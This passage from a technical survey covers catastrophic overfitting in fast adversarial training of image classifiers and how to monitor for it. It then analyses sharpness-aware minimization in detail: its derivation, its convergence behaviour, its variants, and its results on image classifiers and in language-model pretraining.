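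On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. N-FGSM, which uses stronger starting noise than random-start FGSM and does not clip the resulting perturbation, reached 1.9%. Removing the step-length rule cut SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draws cut it by only 0.2 points. Although the paper emphasizes varied perturbations, these results suggest that step length matters more. On CIFAR-10, the rule set the step to its maximum almost throughout, so it had little to correct.

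### The remedies under one protocol

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty training methods on CIFAR-10, all with the same ResNet-18 architecture, schedule and perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations for AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 1,996 |
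| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 5,612 |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 32.5 ± 25.3% | 2,943 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 6,954 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 7,027 |

The last row is the fair comparison because the one-step methods also use averaged weights. N-FGSM comes within three points of that row in little more than a quarter of the time. GradAlign is no better than N-FGSM and takes almost three times as long. ELLE's large spread is consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%, so one run probably collapsed.

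These figures understate how often training collapses. Pan and Yao evaluate the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, and weight averaging delays the damage. Plain FGSM therefore scores 37.3% even though its training collapses.

### Collapse as drift in the weights

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches of plain FGSM training. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% under PGD. Along a straight line from the averaged to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by about three quarters.

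Pan concludes that the weights drift into collapse because training doesn't prevent it, even though training doesn't reward it either. This challenges the account based on the bent loss. However, the protocol uses strong label smoothing, which keeps the loss above roughly 1.5 even for perfect predictions, compared with 2.3 for random guessing. A change of a few percent in the loss is therefore a larger share of the possible improvement than it looks.

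Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. This adds no passes because the protocol already measures that accuracy every epoch. Pan applied it to a one-step method that also penalizes differences between clean and attacked outputs. Two of four runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan acknowledges that four successes are weak evidence. Resets do not work for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually deteriorates too. Timing also matters, since one run with a 10-point threshold reset an epoch later and ended at 7.9%.

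Zhao and colleagues also look for the cause in the weights. They compare the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model responds to a hidden trigger pattern, and they found unusually large weights in collapsed networks. For each convolutional weight w, they add the penalty

exp(|w − w̄|/w̄ − 10) · |w − w̄|

where w̄ is the average magnitude of the layer's weights. The penalty is tiny until a weight is about ten times w̄ away from w̄. In a separate test on ordinary training, it raised the training time only from 15.4 to 15.5 minutes. With random-start FGSM at 16/255, it prevented the collapse in all three runs and gave 15.7% under AutoAttack. GradAlign's best checkpoint before its collapse had 17.0%, so the penalty bought stability but not a more robust model.

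*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsing model almost completely forgets features shared by several classes. This does not explain why the forgetting is so sudden.

### Monitoring a training run

Training loss, clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy can all look normal during a collapse. Running PGD on a small batch at regular intervals is a better check, and Wong and colleagues used it to stop training early. A ten-step attack on one batch in every 100 adds about 5% more backward passes to FGSM training. An attack that is too weak can miss the collapse. In Pan's runs, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten steps defeated the model.

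Checking robustness once per epoch is too infrequent to give a warning, because an epoch in Pan's setup has about 383 batches and the main drop in robustness took only 75. The cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction was an earlier sign, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before that drop.

PertAlign, from Teymourian and colleagues, is a signal that takes less compute. It is the cosine between the input gradients before and after the attack step, and one-step training can provide both gradients with almost no extra computation. In their FGSM run, PertAlign began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. The first-order error of the loss is another possible signal, since *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found that it jumps when collapse occurs.

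When an alarm goes off, the remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the drop and continue with a shorter step or a multi-step attack. Restarting from the collapsed weights is risky. Zhao and colleagues temporarily restored robustness by fine-tuning on clean images, but the collapse tended to recur.

Even a run that raises no alarm needs a final test with AutoAttack. One of Pan's collapsed networks kept a cosine of 0.85 and 59.2% accuracy under PGD on held-out images, but only 7.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on the test set. Its clean accuracy was 92.6%, about 13 points higher than in the runs that stayed robust. A gap that large is also a reason to suspect collapse.

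## Applying the same procedure to the weights: sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is one-step adversarial training with the perturbation applied to the weights instead of the input. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to make models more accurate on new, unmodified data. The perturbation tests whether the training loss stays low when the weights change slightly, rather than simulating an attack. Foret and colleagues took a loss that stays low as a sign that the loss will also be low on new data.

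### From the objective to the algorithm

Let w be the weights, L(w) the clean loss averaged over the training examples, and ρ the radius of a ball around w. SAM tries to minimize

φ(w) = max over ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w + e)

The difference φ(w) − L(w) is the sharpness at w. Foret and colleagues motivate the objective with a bound. Under some technical conditions and with high probability, the expected loss on new data is at most φ(w) plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². Their algorithm replaces that term with ordinary weight decay.

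To first order, L(w + e) is L(w) + e·∇L(w), where ∇ now means the gradient with respect to the weights. The best e in an ℓ2 ball points along this gradient, which gives the following update:

1. Compute ∇L(w) on a batch.
2. Set e = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖₂.
3. Compute the gradient again on the same batch, at w + e.
4. Return to w and take the step w ← w − η∇L(w + e), where η is the step size.

Each update needs two backpropagations, so SAM takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Foret and colleagues also derived the perturbation for other norms, but ℓ2 typically worked best.

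Putting the best e back into the linear approximation gives

φ(w) = L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖₂ + O(ρ²)

As with inputs, the error is at most βρ²/2, where β bounds the curvature. But each example has its own input gradient, while the weight gradient here is an average over many examples.

The loss L = ½(10w₁² + w₂²) is ten times as curved along w₁ as along w₂. At w = (1, 1), the loss is 5.5 and its gradient is (10, 1). With ρ = 0.1, SAM moves the weights to about (1.0995, 1.0100), where the gradient is (10.995, 1.010). The first-order expansion gives a worst-case loss of 6.505, and the true value is 6.555.

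The steep component of the gradient has grown by 10% and the shallow one by only 1%. With η = 0.04, an ordinary step moves the weights to (0.600, 0.960) and a SAM step moves them to (0.560, 0.960), so SAM shrinks the steep coordinate more. For any quadratic loss, SAM multiplies the gradient's component along a direction of curvature λ by 1 + ρλ/‖∇L(w)‖. This factor grows as the gradient shrinks, so SAM differs most from ordinary training near a minimum.

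### Where Danskin's theorem enters

If a single perturbation e* maximizes L(w + e) over the ball, Danskin's theorem gives

∇φ(w) = ∇L(w + e*)

so leaving out the derivative of e* with respect to w is exact. SAM's e is only a one-step estimate of e*, and the full gradient of the loss at that estimate has two parts:

∇[L(w + e(w))] = ∇L(w + e) + (de/dw)ᵀ∇L(w + e)

SAM drops the second part. Let u be the unit vector along ∇L(w), and let H be the Hessian of L with respect to the weights. The dropped term is

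(ρ/‖∇L(w)‖) H(I − uuᵀ)∇L(w + e)

The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the component of a vector along u. If e is an exact maximizer on the surface of the ball, the gradient at w + e points along u, so nothing remains. Usually the gradient is not quite parallel to u, and a perpendicular component remains. To leading order, the dropped term is (ρ²/‖∇L(w)‖)H(I − uuᵀ)Hu. Because the gradient norm is in the denominator, this term is small when the gradient is large but can be large when the gradient is small.

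The table compares four gradients for the quadratic example, at the original weights and close to the minimum.

| Gradient | At w = (1, 1) | At w = (0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | (10, 1) | (0.100, 0.010) |
| SAM | (10.9950, 1.0100) | (1.095, 0.020) |
| SAM with the dropped term restored | (10.9959, 1.0091) | (1.183, −0.068) |
| Exact worst-case loss | (10.9958, 1.0091) | (1.100, 0.011) |

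At (1, 1), the dropped term is about 0.0009 in each coordinate, and restoring it improves the approximation. Near the minimum, restoring it makes the second component negative, so a descent step would push w₂ away from its best value, zero. This might explain why Foret and colleagues found, to their surprise, that restoring the term made models less accurate in an experiment, a result they said needed further investigation.

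Changing the direction of the one-step perturbation can also improve it. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proves that, for a large enough radius, the gradient at SAM's perturbed point is a better direction for finding the maximum than the gradient at w, and that some combination of the two is better still. The proof uses a second-order expansion, which may be inaccurate at a large radius, so the result is most reliable for quadratic losses. In the example at (1, 1), the loss at SAM's perturbed point is only 0.00004 below the maximum, and using the direction of the gradient at that point removes nearly all of that gap.

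### Explicit penalties on the weight gradient

One can also train on the first-order expansion directly. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, minimize L(w) + λ‖∇L(w)‖₂. The gradient of this objective is

∇L(w) + λHu

They estimate Hu by a finite difference, [∇L(w + ru) − ∇L(w)]/r, for a small r. Collecting terms gives the update direction

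(1 − α)∇L(w) + α∇L(w + ru), with α = λ/r

When α = 1, the plain gradient cancels, leaving SAM's update. The same cancellation turns Finlay and Oberman's input-gradient penalty into a one-step attack. For a quadratic loss, the finite difference is exact, so SAM's update is gradient descent on L + ρ‖∇L‖₂.

Separating λ from r lets a practitioner choose the strength of the penalty independently of the distance at which the second gradient is computed. With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, for example, the update averages the two gradients. Zhao and colleagues usually obtained slightly lower test errors than SAM, but they tuned α on top of SAM's best settings, which gave their method an advantage in the comparison. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) penalizes the gradients of only a few layers, chosen during training, to avoid most of the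 added computation.

### What remains at a minimum

At a minimum of L the gradient is zero, so the first-order penalty vanishes. The worst-case loss is still higher than L, by

½ρ²λ₁ + O(ρ³)

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of H. The worst perturbation points along the corresponding eigenvector, in either direction. At the minimum of the quadratic example, e = (0.1, 0) and e = (−0.1, 0) both raise the loss by 0.05. They tie, and their gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so φ has a kink there like the one in |x|.

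This kink keeps SAM from settling. Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, proved that on a convex quadratic with a single steepest direction and η < 1/(2λ₁), SAM ends in a two-point cycle from almost every starting point. The weights jump back and forth across the minimum along the steepest direction, at distance

ηρλ₁/(2 − ηλ₁)

In the example with η = 0.04, this distance is 0.025. At (0.025, 0), SAM perturbs the weights to (0.125, 0), where the gradient is 1.25, and then moves by 0.05 from the original weights to (−0.025, 0). The next step returns them to (0.025, 0). Meanwhile, w₂ shrinks by about 6% per step, so the remaining movement is entirely along w₁.

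Bartlett and colleagues point out that the cycle does not solve the min-max problem, whose solution is the minimum itself. The weights keep moving because a fixed step size prevents a subgradient method from settling at a kink. The one-step approximation is not the cause, since at both points of the cycle SAM's perturbation is the true maximizer and its gradient is exactly the one from Danskin's theorem.

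### Which sharpness SAM reduces

Large networks usually have many minima, often connected in long valleys, so the second-order term can determine which minimum training reaches. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) compares three ways of measuring the increase in loss at distance ρ. In the table, λ_min is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of H and D is the number of weights.

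| Direction of the perturbation | Increase at a minimum | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst direction | ½ρ²λ₁ | 0.05 |
| Along the gradient | ½ρ²λ_min | 0.005 |
| Average over random directions | ρ² tr H/(2D) | 0.0275 |

The gradient has no direction at the minimum, so the second row gives the lowest value approached from nearby points. SAM's objective uses the worst direction, and its one-step estimate uses the gradient direction. The proof of Foret and colleagues' bound uses the average, which is never greater than the worst case.

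An optimizer that fully minimized the one-step loss L(w + e(w)) would reduce λ_min, which puts little constraint on the curvature in the steepest direction. This is why the restored term in the earlier example pushed w₂ away from zero. It turned the gradient towards the shallow direction, where a one-step perturbation increases the loss less. Wen and colleagues prove that SAM, which drops this term, instead reduces λ₁, the sharpness it was meant to reduce, when it uses the full training set. Analysing either of SAM's two approximations without the other leads to a wrong conclusion.

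Their proof describes two phases. First SAM behaves like ordinary gradient descent until it comes close to the valley of minima. Then it bounces across the valley while drifting slowly along it. To see where the drift comes from, let v be the unit vector along the perturbation, and expand the gradient:

∇L(w + ρv) = ∇L(w) + ρHv + ½ρ²T(v, v) + O(ρ³)

Here T holds the third derivatives of L. During the bouncing, v is close to the top eigenvector and changes sign at every step, so the first two terms also change sign and nearly cancel over two steps. The third term contains v twice, so it keeps its sign and accumulates. When v is the top eigenvector, this term equals ½ρ²∇λ₁, so the weights drift towards minima with a smaller λ₁. SAM obtains this third-derivative effect from two ordinary gradients. Bartlett and colleagues found the same effect independently.

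The loss (xy − 1)² has a valley of this kind along the curve xy = 1. The largest Hessian eigenvalue on the curve is 2(x² + y²), which is 8.5 at (2, 0.5) and falls to its lowest value, 4, at (1, 1). *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (Si and Yun, 2023) includes a plot in which gradient descent stops at a nearby minimum, while SAM travels along the curve towards (1, 1). If x and y are the weights of a two-layer linear network, every point on the curve computes the same function, so this movement lowers the curvature without changing the network's predictions.

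With one example per update, SAM reduces a different quantity, the trace of the Hessian. Suppose that the model has one numerical output f and fits every example exactly. The Hessian of a single example's loss is then a positive number times ∇f∇fᵀ, which has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so its largest eigenvalue equals its trace. Averaging over the examples gives the trace of the full Hessian. Wen and colleagues prove that per-example SAM drifts towards minima with a smaller trace. Cevher's lectures contain this per-example form of SAM's objective, with a separate weight perturbation for each example inside the average.

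The theory does not settle the case used in practice, where each batch contains several examples but not all of them. The steepest directions can then differ between batches, and the gradient cannot align with all of them. The per-example proof also requires a loss that reaches its minimum at the target, such as squared error, so it does not cover cross-entropy with ordinary labels.

The full-batch result requires both η ln(1/ρ) and ρ/η to be small. Foret and colleagues' ImageNet runs started with η = 1 and ρ = 0.05, which makes the first quantity about 3. Their schedule then lowered η towards zero, which makes the second large. The theorem therefore does not directly describe these runs, although the mechanism it gives is convincing.

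### Convergence with a fixed radius

Si and Yun analysed SAM as practitioners use it, with a constant ρ and a normalized gradient. For full-batch training on smooth, strongly convex losses, the gap between the best loss found in T steps and the minimum shrinks at a rate of about 1/T². They use a smaller step size for larger T, which also shrinks the cycle. For smooth losses that are not convex, they prove only that the average squared gradient norm falls to about β²ρ², and they give an example where a remainder of order ρ² is unavoidable.

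With random batches, a remainder of order ρ² appears in all their bounds, even for strongly convex losses. To see why, consider two training examples with losses (3/2)(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². Their average is smallest at w = 0.5, where their gradients are −1.5 and 1.5 and cancel. SAM with ρ = 0.1 computes each gradient at a point 0.1 further from that example's own optimum, which changes the gradients to −1.8 and 1.6. They cancel instead at w = 0.55, however small the step size is. This point minimizes the average of the two worst-case losses, so SAM has solved the per-example robust problem, and it has failed to converge only if the goal is to minimize the clean loss.

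Adly and Le (2026) show in *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that the gradient norm can stall at exactly βρ, for example on a quadratic of curvature β with step size 1/β. They prevent this by limiting the radius to a fixed fraction of ‖∇L(w)‖/β near a stationary point. On a smooth test function of five variables, ordinary SAM's gradient norm was still 0.007 after 10,000 updates. A clipped variant, whose radius also shrinks with the gradient earlier in training, reached 10⁻¹⁰ in 136 updates.

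Another remedy is unnormalized SAM, which sets e = ρ∇L(w), so the perturbation shrinks automatically near a minimum but grows without limit when the gradient is large. Oikonomou and Loizou (2026), in *Curvature-Scaled Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, prove that this variant diverges on the loss w⁴/4 from distant starting points. Gradient descent with a fixed step also diverges, but only from farther out. Their method divides the perturbation by an upper bound on the local curvature, such as L₀ + L₁‖∇L(w)‖ for constants L₀ and L₁. The perturbation is then proportional to the gradient when the gradient is small, and stays below ρ/L₁ when it is large. They also scale the update step by the curvature bound at the perturbed point, and prove without assuming convexity that the smallest squared gradient norm over T steps falls in proportion to 1/T.

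Exact convergence may weaken the drift towards flatter minima. In Wen and colleagues' analysis, the drift per step is proportional to ηρ², so it fades if the radius ρ shrinks to zero with the gradient. This is consistent with Si and Yun's plot, where unnormalized SAM stops near the first minimum it reaches, much as gradient descent does. Adly and Le do not claim that their method finds flatter minima. A proof that the gradient vanishes is therefore not evidence that a variant keeps SAM's main effect.

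### Perturbing inputs and weights together

Adversarial training also has a generalization problem. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. After 200 epochs, its robust accuracy was 84% on training images but only 43% on test images. After epoch 103, the gap opened and the robust loss began to rise more steeply when they moved the weights in random directions. They recomputed the attacks for every set of moved weights. Earlier studies, which had found no clear connection between this steepness and the gap, had reused attacks on the original weights and so underestimated the loss.

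Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), adds a worst-case change v to the weights while each image has its own worst-case change δᵢ:

min over w of max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(w + v, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

All images share the same v, so v has to raise their average loss. The maximum over v and the average cannot be exchanged, because each image would then get its own weight perturbation. Wu and colleagues write that the two maximizations are not exchangeable, but strictly, their order does not matter as long as v is shared.

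In each layer, the norm of v may be at most a fraction γ of the norm of the weights. The limit is relative because weights can differ greatly in size between layers, and because ReLU networks can be rescaled without changing their function, for example by multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10. Such rescaling does change the effect a perturbation of fixed length can have, which is a problem for SAM's fixed radius ρ.

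One update works as follows:

1. Run PGD on the images with the weights at w + v, where v starts at zero.
2. Take one normalized gradient step on v to raise the average loss on the attacked images, and project v back to its size limit in each layer.
3. Compute the weight gradient at w + v on the attacked images.
4. Subtract v again and apply the gradient at w, so that w ← w − η∇L(w + v).

One can repeat the first two steps, but one round was enough for good results. Danskin's theorem has the same role as before, with v and all the δᵢ together as the perturbation. Ten-step PGD training needs eleven backward passes per update and AWP adds one, so the extra computation is about 9%.

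A flat loss is not enough for high robust accuracy. Of the methods Wu and colleagues compared, adversarial training with early stopping had the flattest robust loss around its weights and the smallest generalization gap. It did not have the best test robustness, because it stopped at only about 60% robust accuracy on the training images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. Small weight perturbations also somewhat improved the best robust accuracy reached during training, but larger ones reduced it significantly. The proposed explanation is that withstanding changes to the weights uses some of the network's capacity, leaving less for withstanding changes to the input.

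## Judging what sharpness-aware minimization gains

SAM has made image classifiers more accurate, often when ordinary training used the same amount of computation. In language-model pretraining, it doubled the computation and made the loss slightly worse, but the models kept more of their abilities when developers later changed the weights. SAM also makes models somewhat more robust to input perturbations, though far less than adversarial training does. Researchers still disagree about why SAM helps.

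### Image classifiers at equal compute

SAM needs two backpropagations per update, so a fair comparison gives stochastic gradient descent (SGD) twice as many epochs. Foret and colleagues trained SGD on both the normal and the doubled schedule and used its better score. They did this on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With strong data augmentation, a wide residual network reached a test error of 1.6% with SAM and 2.2% with SGD on CIFAR-10, and 12.8% and 16.1% on CIFAR-100. For their most heavily regularized network, the errors on CIFAR-100 were closer, at 10.3% with SAM and 10.6% with SGD.

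On ImageNet, the table pairs runs that took about the same computation.

| Network | SAM, 100 epochs | SGD, 200 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs | SGD, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.2% | 20.9% | 19.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 19.2% | 20.3% | 18.5% | 20.9% |

At the smaller budget, SAM does slightly worse than SGD on ResNet-50 and better on the larger networks. At the larger budget, SAM does better on every network, partly because SGD had begun to overfit. SAM trained for 200 epochs still beats SGD's best result at any training length by 0.9 to 1.8 points.

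SAM improved accuracy most when the training labels included wrong ones. When Foret and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 26.2% with SGD and 77.9% with SAM. The best method designed for noisy labels reached 81.0%.

Later results on clean labels are more mixed. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer residual network with and without SAM for 100 epochs each, so SAM used twice the computation. SAM raised accuracy from 76.5% to 78.8% on CIFAR-100, but only from 57.4% to 57.9% on Tiny ImageNet. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the gain was 0.2 points.

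### Language-model pretraining

In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models on web text with AdamW (the usual optimizer for such models), SAM, and their own variant, Functional-SAM. The table gives the loss on held-out text when the amount of training data grows with model size.

| Parameters | AdamW | SAM | Functional-SAM |
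|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.63 |
| 43 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
| 118 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | Numerical failure | 2.61 |

Singh and colleagues attribute SAM's poor results to the model's confidence in its predictions. The Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights has two parts, one from the curvature of the cross-entropy in the output scores and the other from the second derivatives of the network's outputs. The first part, like curvature in the input, nearly vanishes when predictions are confident, so a model can lower it by becoming more confident, whether or not its predictions are right. In image classifiers both parts contributed comparably to the gradient of SAM's penalty, while in language models the first part dominated.

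Functional-SAM closes part of this loophole. By the chain rule, the weight gradient is the transposed Jacobian of the outputs times the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. SAM evaluates both factors at the perturbed weights, while Functional-SAM evaluates only the Jacobian there and the loss derivative at the original weights. The version in the table also rescales the perturbation with the statistics that AdamW already keeps.

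Functional-SAM's loss was 0.02 to 0.06 lower than AdamW's after the same number of steps, but it used twice the computation. AdamW might well have gained more from that extra computation. For the 118-million-parameter model, AdamW reached a loss of 3.28 in a run of 10,000 steps and 3.12 in the run shown here, which used roughly twice as much data. The two runs also differed in learning rate, but the 0.16 difference in loss is far larger than the 0.02 that Functional-SAM gained.

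### The radius and the number of examples sharing a perturbation

Foret and colleagues tried radii ρ from 0.01 to 0.5 and recommend 0.05 as a default. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy peaked at 95.5% for ρ = 0.2 and fell to 94.5%, the same as SGD's, for ρ = 0.5. For language models, Singh and colleagues found that SAM did best at 0.1, their smallest nonzero radius, but still did worse than AdamW. They infer that the best radius is zero. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used 0.05 and also got a pretraining loss similar to AdamW's or worse, which supports that inference.

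A less obvious setting is m, the number of training examples that share one weight perturbation. Foret and colleagues found that a small residual network generalized better as m decreased. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022), Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared several kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Perturbations shared by 128 examples clearly helped, while random perturbations helped only marginally and a single perturbation computed from the whole training set did not help substantially. This fits poorly with SAM's original justification, which relies on a generalization bound that uses one perturbation for the entire training set.

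Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, attribute the effect to differences between the examples' gradients. To first order, SAM penalizes each group by ρ times the norm of the group's average gradient. The two examples from the previous section have gradients of −1.5 and 1.5 at w = 0.5. If they share a perturbation, the penalty is zero because their gradients cancel, whereas the average penalty is 1.5ρ if each has its own.

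For unnormalized SAM, the average penalty over random groups has a simple form:

(ρ/2)‖∇L‖² + (ρ/(2m)) tr V

Here V is the covariance of the single-example gradients. Halving m doubles the second term, which can stay positive at a minimum of the average loss. For losses such as cross-entropy, V is close to the Hessian near such a minimum, so the term penalizes the Hessian's trace. As a test, Luo and colleagues started training from a known bad minimum, and SAM escaped it faster when m was smaller.

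A small m slows training on a single processor, which must compute the perturbations one after another. With several processors, each can compute a perturbation from its own share of the batch, which also reduces communication between them. The hardware can therefore change m, and with it the method. A batch of 1,024 images gives m = 128 on eight processors and m = 1,024 on one, so a published result may not carry over to a different machine.

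*VASSO* (2025) argues that the objective for a given m is ill-posed because it depends on how one divides the data into groups. Suppose four examples have losses w, −w, w and −w. If the first two share one perturbation and the last two share another, the losses in each pair cancel and no perturbation raises their average. If the first is instead paired with the third and the second with the fourth, the worst-case average is higher by ρ. In practice, training draws its groups at random, so it minimizes an average over groupings, which is well defined.

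### Whether flatness explains the gains

Foret and colleagues confirmed that SAM finds flatter minima. In a wide residual network, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 24 after training with SGD and 1.0 after training with SAM. Researchers dispute whether this flatness causes SAM's better accuracy.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised the best-known objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), which is that rescaling the weights can change the sharpness without changing the function. On the loss (xy − 1)² from the previous section, the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same network, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 4 at the first and 200 at the second. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.02 at (1, 1) and 1.0 at (10, 0.1).

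Adaptive SAM, or ASAM, corrects for scale by limiting each weight's change relative to the weight's size. If x and y start on the curve xy = 1 and change by fractions a and b, the loss becomes ((1 + a)(1 + b) − 1)², wherever on the curve they started. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, ASAM's best accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 95.5% for SAM, so correcting for scale made little difference there.

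Symmetries other than rescaling can also affect flatness measures. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, adds the same vector to every class's weights in the last layer. This changes every output score by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but a popular flatness measure can grow without limit. Scaling the perturbation limit to the size of the weights does not remove this problem, since the shift changes that size.

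Correlational evidence is also mixed. Foret and colleagues cite a comparison of 40 measures in which one based on sharpness correlated best with generalization. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues found weak and sometimes reversed correlations. One reply is that these studies may measure the wrong kind of sharpness, because Foret and colleagues found that sharpness predicts generalization better when fewer examples share a perturbation. But the language-model results are hard to reconcile with any simple link between sharpness and generalization. In the 24-million-parameter model, SAM reduced the largest eigenvalue from 10.6 to 2.7 and the trace by about a third, yet reached a higher loss than AdamW.

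The results with wrong labels suggest instead that SAM mainly keeps a network from memorizing mislabelled or unusual examples. But memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Functional-SAM lowered the loss at equal steps in language models that saw each batch of text only once, which leaves little opportunity to memorize. Singh and colleagues attribute the improvement to the change in how the outputs depend on the weights. Their experiments support this explanation better than one based on flatness in general, because SAM and Functional-SAM both reduced curvature but only Functional-SAM improved on AdamW.

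### From weight changes to input changes

A network that tolerates changes to its weights might also tolerate changes to its input, because both affect the first layer. Zhang and colleagues make this argument informally, and it can be made exact for a fully connected first layer. Let W be that layer's weight matrix, so that the rest of the network receives z = Wx, and let q be the gradient of one example's loss with respect to z. Then

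∇_W L = qxᵀ and ∇ₓL = Wᵀq

and therefore

‖∇ₓL‖₂ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖₂) · ‖∇_W L‖

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm and the weight gradient's norm is the square root of its summed squared entries. If an example's weight gradient is small, its input gradient must be small too, unless W is large compared with x. This fits the observation of Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, that input gradients shrink during ordinary training, and that they do so sooner for typical images than for unusual ones.

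The argument also works for larger perturbations. Changing the input by δ has exactly the same effect as changing the weights by E = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖₂², because (W + E)x = W(x + δ). If an example's loss stays low under every weight change of length up to ρ, it also stays low under every input change of ℓ2 length up to ρ‖x‖₂/‖W‖. With ‖x‖₂ = 10, ‖W‖ = 2 and ρ = 0.05, this bound on the input change is 0.25.

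Real training weakens this guarantee. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position in the image, so the required change E is usually impossible. SAM also controls the average loss of a group of examples under a shared perturbation, and the examples' gradients can cancel even when each is large.

Opazo gives a small example of such cancellation. Three training examples have the input 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, where the three weight gradients are nonzero but sum to zero. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss of a label-1 example by 0.0023. The flatness-based robustness certificate in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) caps the increase at 0.00001, because it leaves out the gradient of the individual example.

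Opazo's corrected bound puts that gradient back. For a change d in the features that enter the last layer, the loss rises by at most

‖d‖₂‖g‖₂ + (D²/8)‖d‖₂²

where g is the gradient with respect to those features and D is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. This has the same form as the earlier expansion for inputs, a gradient penalty plus a curvature term. On five trained CIFAR-10 networks, for feature changes of 0.1%, the omitted gradient term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term in the certificate.

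The flat, confident regions around adversarial examples, mentioned earlier, are another of Walter and colleagues' findings, and the error does not affect it.

The earlier result from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, that stochastic gradient descent limits input curvature, also depends on the size of the weights. It predicts lower curvature at larger learning rates, provided a sum over layers does not shrink as the learning rate grows. The first layer's term in that sum is essentially ‖x‖²/‖W‖², the inverse square of the factor in the gradient bound above. If a larger learning rate also makes the weights grow, this term shrinks, and input curvature may not fall.

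### Measured robustness to input attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested SAM-trained networks with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, a quarter of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The table shows results for the 18-layer network, with the last row showing adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 128/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
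| Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

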